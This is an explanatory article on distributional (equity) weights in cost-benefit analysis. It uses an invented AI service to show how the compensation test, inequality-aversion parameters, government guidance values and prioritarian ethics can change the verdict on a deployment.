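# Equity-weighted welfare analysis of AI deployments

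## What a weighted verdict on an AI system is

Equity-weighted welfare analysis is a method for judging a change that makes some people richer and others poorer. The analyst multiplies each person's gain or loss by a *distributional weight*, which many economists call an *equity weight*, and adds up the results. The weight is larger for people with lower incomes. Adler (2013), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*, traces the literature to the 1950s and notes that the World Bank used such weights for a time. Under this method, an AI system can bring its winners more money than it takes from its losers and still count as harmful if the losers are poor enough.

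### Adding up gains and losses

Weighting changes the last step of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In the ordinary version, an analyst compares the world with the AI system in use to the world without it and records how each person's situation differs. Some differences, such as a pay cut or a lower price, are already in money. To put the others, such as an hour saved or a better diagnosis, on the same scale, the analyst uses *willingness to pay*, the most money a person would give up for a benefit. For a loss, the usual counterpart is the least money the person would accept to put up with it. The analyst then adds up the amounts, and the deployment passes if the total is positive.

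In an invented example that later sections reuse, an AI service makes 1,000 people with incomes of $100,000 better off by $300 each. Another 1,000 people, with incomes of $25,000, lose $100 each, perhaps because the service now does some of the work they used to sell. The gains add up to $300,000 and the losses to $100,000. The unweighted net gain is $200,000, so the service passes.

If the incomes are swapped, the people on $25,000 gain $300 and the people on $100,000 lose $100. The total is still +$200,000, because it counts every dollar equally, regardless of who gains or loses it.

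Willingness to pay also tilts the sum towards the rich because people with more money will pay more for the same thing. In one version of Adler's simple model of safety policy, a person earning $100,000 would pay about $99.50 to cut the risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, while a person earning $20,000 would pay $3.84. Adler concedes that this gap is wider than real behaviour suggests. On the model's figures, moving a hazard from a rich neighbourhood to a poor one counts as a gain, even if nobody in the poor neighbourhood is compensated.

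### The compensation test

The standard reason for accepting such a total as a verdict dates from 1939. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* traces it to an argument about the Corn Laws, British restrictions on imported grain whose repeal in 1846 hurt landlords. The economist Roy Harrod had argued that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if everyone affected was treated as equal in some sense, and Lionel Robbins held that economists had no basis for that assumption. To get around the dispute, Nicholas Kaldor proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners could more than compensate the losers. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, built a general theory on this proposal, which economists now call the Kaldor-Hicks test or the compensation test.

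The AI service passes the compensation test easily. Each winner could give $100 to one loser, which would put the losers back where they started and leave every winner $200 ahead. If the winners actually paid, nobody would be worse off and somebody would be better off, which economists call a *Pareto improvement*. If they could pay but don't, the change is a *potential* Pareto improvement, the term Feldman uses in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* for what the test detects. In the example nobody pays, so the people on $25,000 remain $100 worse off.

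Hicks was uneasy about this. He observed that past reforms had usually gone through without compensation, so that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims", and he wanted economists to consider each reform together with some scheme for compensating the losers. Many later defenders of the unweighted sum would leave compensation to the tax system.

An unweighted sum gives everyone equal weight, which is as much a choice as any other set of weights. Hicks made this point about earlier economists who had added up satisfactions, remarking that equal weights are "just one possible system of weights like the rest". He wrongly believed that the compensation test avoided the difficulty. Hendren (2020) notes that the test is mathematically the same as giving everyone a weight of 1, whatever their income.

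The test is also inconsistent, because it can approve a change and then approve its reversal. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*, construct a case in which two people with identical preferences trade places. The swap passes because the person who moves up would pay more for the move than the person who moves down would need in compensation. Once they have traded places, the reverse swap passes for the same reason. Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that giving each person a permanent weight doesn't fix this. The weights have to change as people's circumstances change, as income-based weights do.

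Equal weighting is also common in machine learning, usually without anyone deliberately choosing it. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that training a model for accuracy amounts to assigning each person one unit of benefit for a correct prediction and weighting everyone equally. In their example, a school uses a model to pick students for extra help before a final exam. Maximising accuracy doesn't account for which students get the help or how much passing would be worth to each of them.

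### From a welfare function to a set of weights

If some weights are unavoidable, the next job is to derive them from something. The usual starting point is a *social welfare function*: a rule that turns a list of everyone's well-being, or in simpler versions everyone's income, into one score for ranking outcomes. Adding up incomes is one such rule. Most work on distributional weights instead puts each income through the *isoelastic function* before adding. For a person with income y, this is

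y^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or ln y when ε = 1.

The parameter ε (epsilon) measures aversion to inequality in income. When ε is above zero the function flattens out as income rises, so each further dollar adds less to the score. Its slope at income y is y^(−ε), which means that a small change Δy in someone's income moves the score by about y^(−ε) × Δy. Adding this up over everyone affected gives the weighted sum:

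Σ w·Δy, with w proportional to y^(−ε).

A person's weight is the slope of the function at that person's income. People whose incomes the AI service doesn't change contribute nothing to the verdict, so the analyst needs no data on them. Adler considers this a major practical advantage.

Two different reasons can justify a positive ε. An extra dollar may do less for someone who already has plenty, and η measures how fast its value falls as a person gets richer. A gain in well-being may also deserve more moral priority when it goes to someone worse off. This is the prioritarian view, and γ measures the strength of that priority. For now, ε stands for whatever mixture of the two a reader accepts.

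If one person has four times another's income, a dollar to the poorer person counts 4^ε times as much as a dollar to the richer one. At ε = 0 the ratio is 1, and the weighted sum is the ordinary sum. At ε = 1 the ratio is 4. Weights are then inversely proportional to income, so equal percentage changes count equally. A loss of $250 to someone on $25,000 exactly offsets a gain of $1,000 to someone on $100,000, since each is 1 per cent of income. At ε = 2 the ratio is 16.

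As ε grows without limit, the analysis approaches *maximin*, the rule that ranks outcomes only by the position of the worst-off person, here the poorest person affected. The OECD's *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis* explains that any project that harms the very worst off then fails and any project that helps them passes, whatever happens to everyone else.

### Where the verdict on the AI service changes

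In the running example, the table sets the winners' weight at 1. The losers have a quarter of the winners' income, so their losses have a weight of 4^ε.

| ε | Relative weight on losses | Gains | Weighted losses | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $300,000 | $100,000 | +$200,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $300,000 | $200,000 | +$100,000 |
| 1 | 4 | $300,000 | $400,000 | −$100,000 |
| 1.4 | 6.96 | $300,000 | $696,000 | −$396,000 |

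Gains are three times losses, so they cancel when 4^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. The sign changes at this value, which is the *break-even parameter* of the deployment. A person should approve of the service if their ε is below it and object if their ε is above it.

For any case with one group of winners and one group of poorer losers, the break-even parameter is ln(gains ÷ losses) divided by ln(winners' income ÷ losers' income). A favourable verdict is therefore harder to overturn when the gains are large relative to the losses and when the two groups' incomes are close together. If the winners of the AI service earned only $50,000, twice the losers' income, the break-even value would double to 1.58. The OECD works through a similar case, in which one person gains €200 and another, with a third of the income, loses €100. The total is positive at an inequality aversion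 of 0.5 and negative at 1, and the formula gives a break-even value of about 0.63.

The size of a weighted total is harder to interpret than its sign because it depends on whose weight is set to 1. The last column of the table is in dollars to a person on $100,000, because that person's weight is 1. If the people on $25,000 had the weight of 1 instead, the total at ε = 1 would be −$25,000 rather than −$100,000, but the judgement would be the same. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising its own proposals, sets the weight to 1 at the national median income. A group's weight is the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. With that exponent, the losers' relative weight in the example is about 6.1 and the AI service fails. HM Treasury also requires analysts to present the weighted figures next to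 the unweighted ones.

An advantage of reporting the break-even value is that the analyst doesn't have to choose an ε for anyone else. The OECD recommends a version of this, calculating the weight that would change the verdict, to avoid the controversy over which weights are right. It also notes that the calculation doesn't establish which values are reasonable, so we can't tell from the calculation alone whether 0.79 is a high bar or a low one.

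### Small changes and large ones

The weights above come from the slope of the function at people's starting incomes, so they are accurate only for small income changes. The changes in the example are small enough that, at ε = 1, applying the logarithm to everyone's actual incomes before and after gives a total of about −$101,000, compared with −$100,000 using fixed weights.

If the stakes were a hundred times larger, each winner would gain $30,000 and each loser would lose $10,000, as might happen if an AI system replaced a good part of someone's job. At ε = 1, fixed weights give a total of −$10 million, while the exact figure is nearly −$25 million. Fixed weights treat the ten-thousandth dollar of loss like the first, although by then the loser is down to $15,000 and each dollar should count for more. They also overstate the later dollars of gain. The exact calculation lowers the break-even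 ε from 0.79 to about 0.62, so fixed weights give the wrong verdict for anyone whose ε lies between those two numbers. Fleurbaey and Hammitt mention a simple repair, averaging each person's weights before and after the change. Here that gives roughly −$27 million, which is much closer to the exact figure. For large changes, though, computing the welfare function directly is just as easy.

### What weights can and cannot reverse

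A deployment from which everyone gains passes at any ε, however unequal the gains, because every weight is positive. For example, an AI service that gave $300 to each person on $100,000 and $1 to each person on $25,000 would pass at every value. Adler describes the underlying property as the Pareto principle, under which the score rises when at least one person's well-being rises and nobody's falls. If the winners in the original example actually paid the losers $100 each, nobody would lose and the service would also pass at every ε. At ε = 1.4, a payment of about $67 would be enough.

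Weights can still change which of two harmless deployments is better. Suppose a second design gave everyone $100. The first, lopsided design is better without weights, by $301,000 to $200,000, but the second is better at ε = 1, by $500,000 to $304,000. An inequality-averse critic may therefore have a good case for the second design, but would be wrong to say that the first does harm.

Weighting can also favour a new technology. If the example is reversed, so that the AI service gives $100 to each person on $25,000 and takes $300 from each person on $100,000, it fails the usual test with a total of −$200,000 but passes the weighted one at ε = 1 with +$100,000. In Adler's safety model, weighting can likewise raise or lower the highest cost per person worth imposing for a policy that protects both groups equally. The weights there make the poorer group's dollar count about 25 times as much as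 the richer group's. If the rich pay for it all, weighting raises the limit from $103.33 to $194.97 each. If everyone pays the same amount, weighting lowers it from $51.67 to $7.54, because most of the weighted cost now falls on people who would rather keep the money. If the poorer group alone gets the protection and pays for it, the limit is $3.84 with or without weights, because the same weight multiplies both the benefit and the cost.

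### The baseline and the boundary

Two choices come before any weighting, and either can settle the verdict by itself.

The baseline is a forecast of the world without the deployment, which need not resemble the present. HM Treasury tells analysts to compare each proposal with *business as usual*, meaning what they expect to happen if current arrangements continue, and warns that this does not mean nothing happens. Suppose a competitor's software would have cost the people on $25,000 half of their $100 anyway. The AI service is then responsible for a loss of $50 each, gains are six times losses, and the break-even parameter rises from 0.79 to 1.29. But if the competitor would also have supplied half of the gains, the ratio returns to three and the break-even value to 0.79. A developer who argues that someone else would have built the service therefore has to apply that argument to the gains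 as well as the losses.

The other choice is whom to count. HM Treasury normally limits an appraisal to residents of the United Kingdom, with exceptions such as foreign aid. In the United States, the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the federal government's instructions for analysing regulations, took a global point of view in some cases, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). Cordes (2026) reports in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the revision was rescinded in January 2025. For an AI service that people use in one country and that displaces paid work in another, the choice of whom to count matters more than any plausible disagreement about ε. If the 1,000 people on $25,000 live abroad and the appraisal counts only residents, it includes $300,000 of gains and no losses, so the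 service passes even under maximin.

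## Weights for the falling value of money

The least controversial reason for weighting gains and losses is that an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists call this the *diminishing marginal utility of income*. It helps explain why willingness to pay tilts the unweighted sum towards the rich, who offer more for the same improvement in their lives because giving up money hurts them less.

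Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, give the example of a policy that is worth $100 to a corporate lawyer and costs a custodial worker $90. The unweighted sum is +$10, which few people would accept as an estimate of the gain in well-being. Acland and Greenberg argue that such errors consistently favour the rich, so they don't even out over many policies, as is commonly claimed, even if some of those policies favour the poor. If two policies produce the same gain in well-being for one group and the same loss for another, and differ only in which group is rich, the unweighted sum always ranks the policy that benefits the rich higher. An agency that relies on it will therefore keep favouring them.

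### From marginal utility to a weight

The correction depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. The usual model measures a person's well-being, U, by applying the isoelastic function with parameter η to that person's income, y. So η describes how people respond to money rather than how much anyone dislikes inequality. (Acland and Greenberg write ε for it, and other sources write μ.) The slope of U is y^(−η), so a 1 per cent rise in income lowers the value of a further dollar by about η per cent.

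The slope can't serve as a weight on its own, because well-being has no natural unit. Multiplying U by a positive number b describes the same preferences but makes every slope b times as large. Dividing by the slope at a reference income, usually the median m, makes b cancel:

w = y^(−η) / m^(−η) = (m / y)^η.

For American households in 2021, Acland and Greenberg use a median income of $78,400. At η = 1, a person on $25,000 then has a weight of 3.14 and a person on $100,000 has a weight of 0.78. A $100 loss to the first person counts as $314 because it hurts them as much as a $314 loss would hurt someone on the median income. The choice of median only sets the unit of measurement and doesn't affect whether the analysis finds a net gain or a net loss.

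If a unit of well-being counts the same whoever enjoys it, η can replace ε, and the AI service in the running example fails at any η above 0.79. Giving moral priority to people who are worse off would add further weight to their gains and losses.

The verdict also depends on which income goes into the formula. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, argues for income after taxes and benefits, since that is what people have to spend. If taxes and benefits turned the losers' $25,000 into $27,000 and the winners' $100,000 into $75,000, the winners would have about 2.8 times the losers' income instead of four times, and the break-even η would rise from 0.79 to about 1.08.

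Acland points out that using one typical income for a whole group also makes the group's weight too low, because the weight rises more as income drops below the middle of the group than it falls as income climbs above it. If half of the losers earned $15,000 and half earned $35,000, their average weight relative to the winners would be about 7.8 at η = 1.3, compared with 6.1 if everyone were assigned the midpoint of $25,000.

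### Utility weights and equity weights

Weights of the form (m/y)^η express no preference for equality itself. Acland and Greenberg call them *utility weights* and reserve *equity weights* for any further multiplier that reflects special concern for the worse off, though other economists use that term for distributional weights in general. In their view, analysts should apply only utility weights, because the value people get from money is a technical question, while how far to favour the worse off is a moral question for accountable decision makers.

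They support this with two policies. The first raises the well-being of the rich by 100 units and lowers that of the poor by 25. The second lowers the well-being of the rich by 100 and raises that of the poor by 75. With an equity weight of 2 on the poor, both policies score 50, although the first raises total well-being and widens the gap between rich and poor, while the second lowers the total and narrows the gap. An official who sees only the score can't tell them apart. Acland and Greenberg would instead report the utility-weighted total together with the equity weight at which the decision would change.

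For the AI service at η = 0.5, weighted gains are $300,000 and weighted losses are $200,000, so the break-even equity weight is 1.5. An official who gives the losers' well-being more than 1.5 times the weight of the winners' should reject the service. At η = 1, weighted losses exceed weighted gains, and the official could approve the service only by counting the losers' well-being at less than three quarters of the winners'. An official can therefore object to the service at η = 1 without any extra concern for equality.

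The complaint about lost information also applies to utility weights. A reader who sees only a weighted total of −$100,000 can't tell that the winners gained $300,000 before weighting, or that the unweighted total was positive. Presenting weighted and unweighted figures together, as HM Treasury requires, is a better remedy than banning one kind of weight.

### How economists estimate η

Economists can estimate η from choices that shift money between good and bad times, and insurance is the clearest case. Suppose a person with $100,000 faces a 10 per cent chance of losing half of it, an expected loss of $5,000. Under the isoelastic function, they would pay up to about $6,700 for full cover if their η is 1, and about $9,100 if it is 2. Decisions about when to save and when to spend give similar evidence. Another method compares how satisfied people at different incomes say they are with their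 lives.

Acland and Greenberg combined 1,727 estimates from 158 studies. The mean was 1.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.04. The interval describes uncertainty about the mean, so single studies can lie well outside it. For Britain, HM Treasury's guidance on comparing present and future costs, *Discounting* (2026), lists 1.0 from the Treasury's 2003 handbook, 1.3 from Layard and colleagues, and 1.5 from Groom and Maddison, who pooled the results of several techniques.

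The table shows the weights that Acland and Greenberg calculate for American households in 2021.

| η | $23,250 (10th percentile) | $44,250 (25th) | $78,400 (median) | $199,365 (90th) | $554,500 (99th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 4.20 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 1.61 | 7.08 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 2.04 | 11.94 | 3.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The choice of η matters most at the extremes, where some economists find the weights implausible. Banzhaf objects that at η = 2 a dollar to someone on $10,000 counts 100 times as much as a dollar to someone on $100,000. Acland and Greenberg answer that for the poorer person an extra $100 a month might mean three meals a day instead of two, while for the richer one it might mean an evening out.

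Acland nevertheless caps the weights at 5 and 0.2 so that effects on very poor people don't outweigh everything else. He concedes that the limits are arbitrary and notes that economists know little about the value of money at the incomes where they apply. In the running example, with a median of $78,400 and η = 1.61, the upper cap would cut the losers' weight from 6.3 to 5, but the service would still fail.

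A deeper problem with the evidence is that insurance choices show how one person values money at different incomes, but a weight compares different people. Acland and Greenberg imagine two people with the same income and tastes who would pay the same for a fishing trip, although one of them enjoys it more. The two people's purchases would not reveal this difference. Acland and Greenberg reply that weights compare groups, so it is enough to assume that easily pleased people are equally common in each group, though they accept that nobody can test this assumption.

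Hammitt (2020) concludes from this, in *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis*, that weights require a moral judgement and cannot be measured, even in principle. That seems right about comparisons between people but too strong about η, because data can show how steeply the value of money falls for a typical person. Using the same curve for typical people with incomes of $25,000 and $100,000 is a judgement, but a mild one, since the alternative is to assume that one group is systematically better at turning money into well-being.

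### The values governments use

In its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) allowed agencies to use utility weights. It set η at 1.4 after considering six kinds of evidence. It did not adopt the mean from Acland and Greenberg's study, because their data contained 75 duplicate estimates. At the Food and Drug Administration in 2024, Acland worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Agencies had little time to try the method, because the Trump administration rescinded the revision early in 2025.

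Britain's February 2026 Green Book keeps an exponent of 1.3 for distributional weights. These are utility weights, because HM Treasury describes the exponent as an estimate of η, the elasticity of marginal utility of income, based on a review of international evidence.

HM Treasury's discounting guidance of the same month sets η at 1.0. The parameter appears there because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. The discount rate is

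1.5% + η × 2% = 3.5%,

where 1.5 per cent covers impatience and the risk of catastrophe, and 2 per cent is the expected growth of consumption per person. With η = 1.3 the rate would be 4.1 per cent, and £1,000 arriving in 30 years would be worth about £300 today instead of £356. Taken together, the two documents imply that a pound to someone with twice the income is worth half as much if that person lives in the future, but only about 41 per cent as much if they are alive now.

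In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review commissioned by HM Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 1.25 both for discounting and for the exponent in the distributional weights, within a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. They call the exponent an inequality-aversion parameter. If it included a moral preference for equality, it could reasonably differ from the figure used for discounting, but HM Treasury's description of it excludes such a preference. Freeman and Groom also recommend rethinking how HM Treasury constructs the weights, including whether they should change over time.

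The next table applies these values to the AI service, with totals in dollars to a person on $100,000.

| Source of η | η | Relative weight on losses | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM Treasury, discounting | 1.0 | 4.00 | −$100,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, recommended | 1.25 | 5.66 | −$266,000 |
| HM Treasury, distribution | 1.3 | 6.06 | −$306,000 |
| OMB, 2023 (rescinded) | 1.4 | 6.96 | −$396,000 |
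| Acland and Greenberg, mean estimate | 1.61 | 9.32 | −$632,000 |

The service fails at every value because all these estimates exceed its break-even η of 0.79. A more productive service could pass at some values and fail at others. If each winner gained $500 instead of $300, the break-even η would be 1.16, and the service would pass at the British discounting value but fail at the British distributional one. At $650 per winner, the break-even would be 1.35, so the service would pass under the Green Book but fail under the 2023 circular.

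### Whose weights they are

Critics of Circular A-4 argued that OMB's weights expressed the views of one administration rather than those of society. The past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis jointly opposed the weights. In the critics' view, economists can estimate who gains and who loses, but have no special authority to decide whose gains matter more. OMB put its formula in a footnote, whereas elected legislators make that decision openly when they pass tax and welfare laws.

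Critics also saw a conflict with the administration's tax policy. President Biden had promised not to raise income taxes on households earning less than $400,000. At η = 1.4, a dollar to a household with that income counts about a tenth as much as a dollar to a median household. The critics asked why a government that valued the money so little wasn't taxing these households much more heavily.

Acland and Greenberg reply that utility weights only convert dollars into well-being and don't express anyone's view of whose gains matter more. This partly answers the objection. η can be estimated without a vote, but using it to rank policies assumes that the government should maximise total well-being, and the public may not agree. The comparison with taxes is weaker, since a tax schedule also reflects how people respond to higher rates and what politicians think they can pass. Going back to the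 unweighted sum doesn't solve the problem, because official guidance would still be imposing weights, all equal to 1.

### Lives and health at an average price

Weights can give wrong results when the amounts they multiply aren't what the affected people would pay. American agencies value a lower risk of death at the same rate for everybody, often about $12 million for each death prevented. This figure, called the *value of a statistical life*, reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,200 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $12 million to prevent one expected death.

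Poorer people would usually pay less than the average for safety, so a uniform figure already raises the value of their benefits. Weighting it by income as well may count the same adjustment twice. In its final text, OMB therefore told agencies not to apply income weights to these values. OMB reasoned that willingness to pay for safety rises with income at the same rate (an elasticity of 1.4) as the value of a dollar falls. If so, the two effects cancel exactly, and the uniform figure is already correctly weighted. However, most estimates from American wage data put the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life between about 0.5 and 0.7.

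The gap can cause mistakes in both directions. Suppose an AI monitoring system would cut the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for people on $25,000, who would also bear its cost. At the uniform rate, the benefit is $120 per person. If a person on the median income would be willing to pay $120 and the elasticity is 0.6, these people would be willing to pay about $60. Their income weight at η = 1.4 is about 4.95.

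If the system costs $100 per person, weighting both the benefit and the cost gives a benefit of $594 and a cost of $495, so the system passes even though the people it protects would rather keep their money. If it costs $40 per person and the analyst weights only the cost, as OMB's rule implies, the benefit stays at $120 while the cost becomes $198, and the system fails although the same people would gladly buy it. Weighting what people would actually pay prevents both errors, but it requires agencies to estimate different values of safety for rich and poor people, which they have avoided doing.

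HM Treasury's guidance handles a related problem by discounting health benefits at 1.5 per cent instead of 3.5 per cent, because an extra year of life, unlike an extra pound, doesn't lose value as people get richer.

### Money as the measuring unit

Many economists defend the unweighted sum as a measure of efficiency that leaves distribution to others. Hammitt argues that efficiency and distribution can't be fully separated, because the size of the total depends on the good in which the analyst measures it, called the *numéraire*.

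His example has two groups of equal size and two health policies, each of which costs everyone the same amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group is one person, and that the poorer person would pay $50,000 for an extra year of life and the richer one $200,000. Each policy costs each person $60,000. Policy A gives the poorer person two extra years, and policy B gives the richer person one.

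| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit in money | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost in money | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Net benefit in money | −$20,000 | +$80,000 |
| Benefit in life years | 2 | 1 |
| Cost in life years | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Net benefit in life years | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The cost in life years is 1.2 for the poorer person, who values a year at $50,000, plus 0.3 for the richer one. Switching the unit from money to life years changes the only policy that passes from B to A. People's preferences are the same in both calculations, and neither contains an explicit weight.

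Changing the unit has the same effect as weighting. Dividing each person's dollars by the price they put on a life year gives the poorer person's dollar four times the weight of the richer person's. The verdict on the AI service can also reverse if the unit is an hour of work. Suppose everyone works 2,000 hours a year and values an hour at their wage. The winners earn $50 an hour, so gaining $300 is worth six hours to each of them. The losers earn $12.50 an hour, so losing $100 is equivalent to losing eight hours for each of them. In total, the winners gain 6,000 hours and the losers lose 8,000. Weighting at η = 1 gives the same verdict, but counting hours doesn't require an estimate of how money affects well-being.

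Hammitt accepts a practical reason to prefer money. Winners can hand money to losers, but nobody can transfer health, so the compensation test makes more sense in dollars. If people could trade every good freely, they would all value a life year at the same market price, and the unit would make no difference. The argument undercuts the claim that an analyst who adds up unweighted dollars has avoided judging whose gains count for more. It doesn't establish that hours or life years are better units than dollars, or that any particular η is correct.

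## Extra priority for people who are worse off

Utility weights account for an extra dollar mattering less to richer people, but they count a unit of well-being equally for everyone. *Prioritarianism* is the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off the recipient is. In the running example, a prioritarian first works out how much $100 affects the well-being of someone on $25,000 and how much $300 affects that of someone on $100,000, then gives extra weight to the poorer person's loss.

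The view became prominent through a 1991 lecture by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) borrows a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel about a parent with one healthy child and one who has a painful condition. If the family moves to a city, the sick child can get special treatment. If the family moves to a suburb, the healthy child will flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child's well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the sick child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total well-being, so it favours the suburb by 34 to 30. Nagel nevertheless thought it more urgent to help the sick child.

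Parfit offers a principle that would explain this: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Each unit on his scale is a benefit of roughly the same size, so rising from 9 to 10 helps a person about as much as rising from 99 to 100. The extra weight given to worse-off people is therefore a moral judgement about equal benefits, whereas η describes how large a benefit a dollar brings.

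Parfit left the amount of priority to judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) expresses the view precisely as the sum of g(w) over everyone, where w is a person's well-being and g is a function that always rises but gets steadily flatter. A common choice for g is the isoelastic function with parameter γ, applied to well-being instead of income. Its slope is w^(−γ), so a small gain to someone with half another person's well-being counts 2^γ times as much as the same gain to that other person. At γ = 0 the view becomes utilitarianism.

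If we take Parfit's figures literally, γ = 1 isn't enough to justify the city, which scores ln 20 + ln 10 = 5.30 against 5.42 for the suburb. The city scores higher only when γ is above about 1.88. A prioritarian parent can therefore still choose the suburb, because the healthy child has five times as much at stake.

### How it differs from its rivals

Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, think it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Prioritarians care about how badly off a person is, whether or not anyone else is better off. Parfit compares this to how people high on a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down.

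The difference affects calculations too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that weights people by rank. With three people, the worst off gets a weight of 3, the next 2 and the best off 1. Suppose a policy raises Able's well-being from 50 to 54, lowers Baker's from 100 to 90 and doesn't affect a third person, Rick. If Rick is at 70, the policy raises the score from 390 to 392. If Rick is at 10, it lowers the score from 230 to 228. Whether the policy counts as an improvement therefore depends on the well-being of someone it doesn't affect. Under such a rule, an analyst judging the AI service would need to know how many unaffected people have incomes between $25,000 and $100,000.

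*Leximin* refines maximin by breaking ties. If the worst-off people fare equally well under two options, it compares the second-worst off, then the third, and so on. *Sufficientism* sets a threshold of "enough". People below the threshold have absolute priority over people above it, and above it a unit of well-being counts the same for everyone. If both groups in the running example have enough, a sufficientist applies only utility weights to the AI service. If the threshold falls between the two groups, a sufficientist rejects the service however large the winners' gains are.

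Three principles separate these views. The *Pigou-Dalton principle* holds that moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them. *Separability* holds that the ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on how well off unaffected people are. *Continuity* holds that sufficiently small changes in people's well-being can't overturn a strict ranking.

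| View | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights by rank | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sufficientism | Not above the threshold | Yes | No |

Any ranking that satisfies all three must be prioritarian, provided that it depends only on well-being, treats people impartially and favours gains that leave nobody worse off. The result doesn't determine the value of γ or someone's reason for adopting the ranking. A prioritarian score is always equivalent to total well-being minus some measure of inequality, so an egalitarian and a prioritarian can use identical weights for different reasons.

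### The case for priority

The argument assumes that well-being can be compared between people. Utilitarians need to compare only people's gains and losses, but prioritarians must also compare how well off people are to begin with, which requires more informative data.

The next premise is that how much a benefit matters depends on more than its size. Matthew Adler supports this by treating each person as having a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. Suppose a policy takes some well-being from Iris, who is better off, and gives the same amount to Juan. Their stakes are equal, so if a person's level of well-being affects the strength of their claim at all, Juan's must be stronger. A utilitarian can deny that it does, and hold that the larger gain should always win in a conflict between two people and that equal gains are a tie. Neither side can derive its principle from something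 the other accepts, so the dispute comes down to which principle seems more plausible.

Even if people's levels of wellbeing matter, they might matter only in comparison with other people's. Prioritarians deny this. How well the ancient Egyptians lived seems irrelevant to whether a policy today is good, yet a rule that weights people by their rank across all of history could make the answer depend on it. Larry Temkin, who defends egalitarianism, has the opposite intuition. He imagines space travellers who can steer a mineral-rich asteroid towards a planet. The inhabitants' lives are the same in two cases, but in the first they are worse off than everyone else in the universe, and in the second they are better off. Temkin thinks the travellers should make a bigger sacrifice to send the asteroid in the first case. Prioritarians reply that the benefit is equally valuable in both, though in the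 second the travellers can regret being unable to send the asteroid to someone needier.

Parfit's best-known argument against egalitarianism is the *levelling-down objection*. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in one respect, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would then be in one way good, because it would end the inequality between sighted and blind people, although it would help nobody. Most egalitarians also value well-being and would call this a disaster overall. Parfit (2012) thinks the objection still holds, because a moral theory can be wrong about which facts count in an outcome's favour even when its final ranking is right. Prioritarianism avoids the problem because, on that view, a loss to the better off that helps nobody is in no way good.

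Temkin answers that the objection assumes an outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. As a counterexample, he describes a woman who could conceive now and have a child whose life would be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child with a happy life. Waiting seems better, yet the first child would never exist to benefit from it. Some prioritarians reply that existing can itself be good for the happy child. Others give up the assumption and ask whether well-being levels of 1, 1, 5 and 5 are better in any respect than levels of 3, 7, 10 and 15. Even if the objection succeeds, it only rules out a rival to prioritarianism. It doesn't apply to utilitarianism either, so it gives utilitarians no reason to adopt a positive γ.

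For policy, a more pressing worry is that giving priority to the worst off can require large sacrifices from others for small gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an extreme case. Darsh and a group of slightly better-off people all have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets headaches. A pill can either stop his headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Leximin requires giving the pill to Darsh, even if there are thousands of people in the group.

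Prioritarianism doesn't require this at moderate values of γ, but it comes close at high ones. If one person has half another's well-being, a small gain to the first counts twice as much at γ = 1, 32 times as much at γ = 5 and about 1,000 times as much at γ = 10. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, emphasise the opposite problem, which is that a utilitarian must accept any loss to a badly off person as long as someone better off gains slightly more. Together, the two worries favour a γ that is positive but not very large, though they don't determine its value within that range.

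### From γ to the weight on a dollar

An extra dollar raises the well-being of a person with income y by y^(−η), and each unit of well-being counts u^(−γ), where u is the person's level of well-being. The weight on a dollar is the product of the two. If η is below 1 and u = y^(1−η)/(1−η), the second factor is proportional to y^(−γ(1−η)). The combined weight is therefore proportional to y^(−ε), with

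ε = η + γ(1−η).

At η = 0.5, the winners from the AI service have twice the losers' well-being because their income is four times as high. Without extra priority, a dollar counts twice as much for the losers as for the winners. At γ = 1, ε is 1 and a dollar counts four times as much for the losers, so the service fails. The result changes at γ ≈ 0.58, which corresponds to the break-even equity weight of 1.5.

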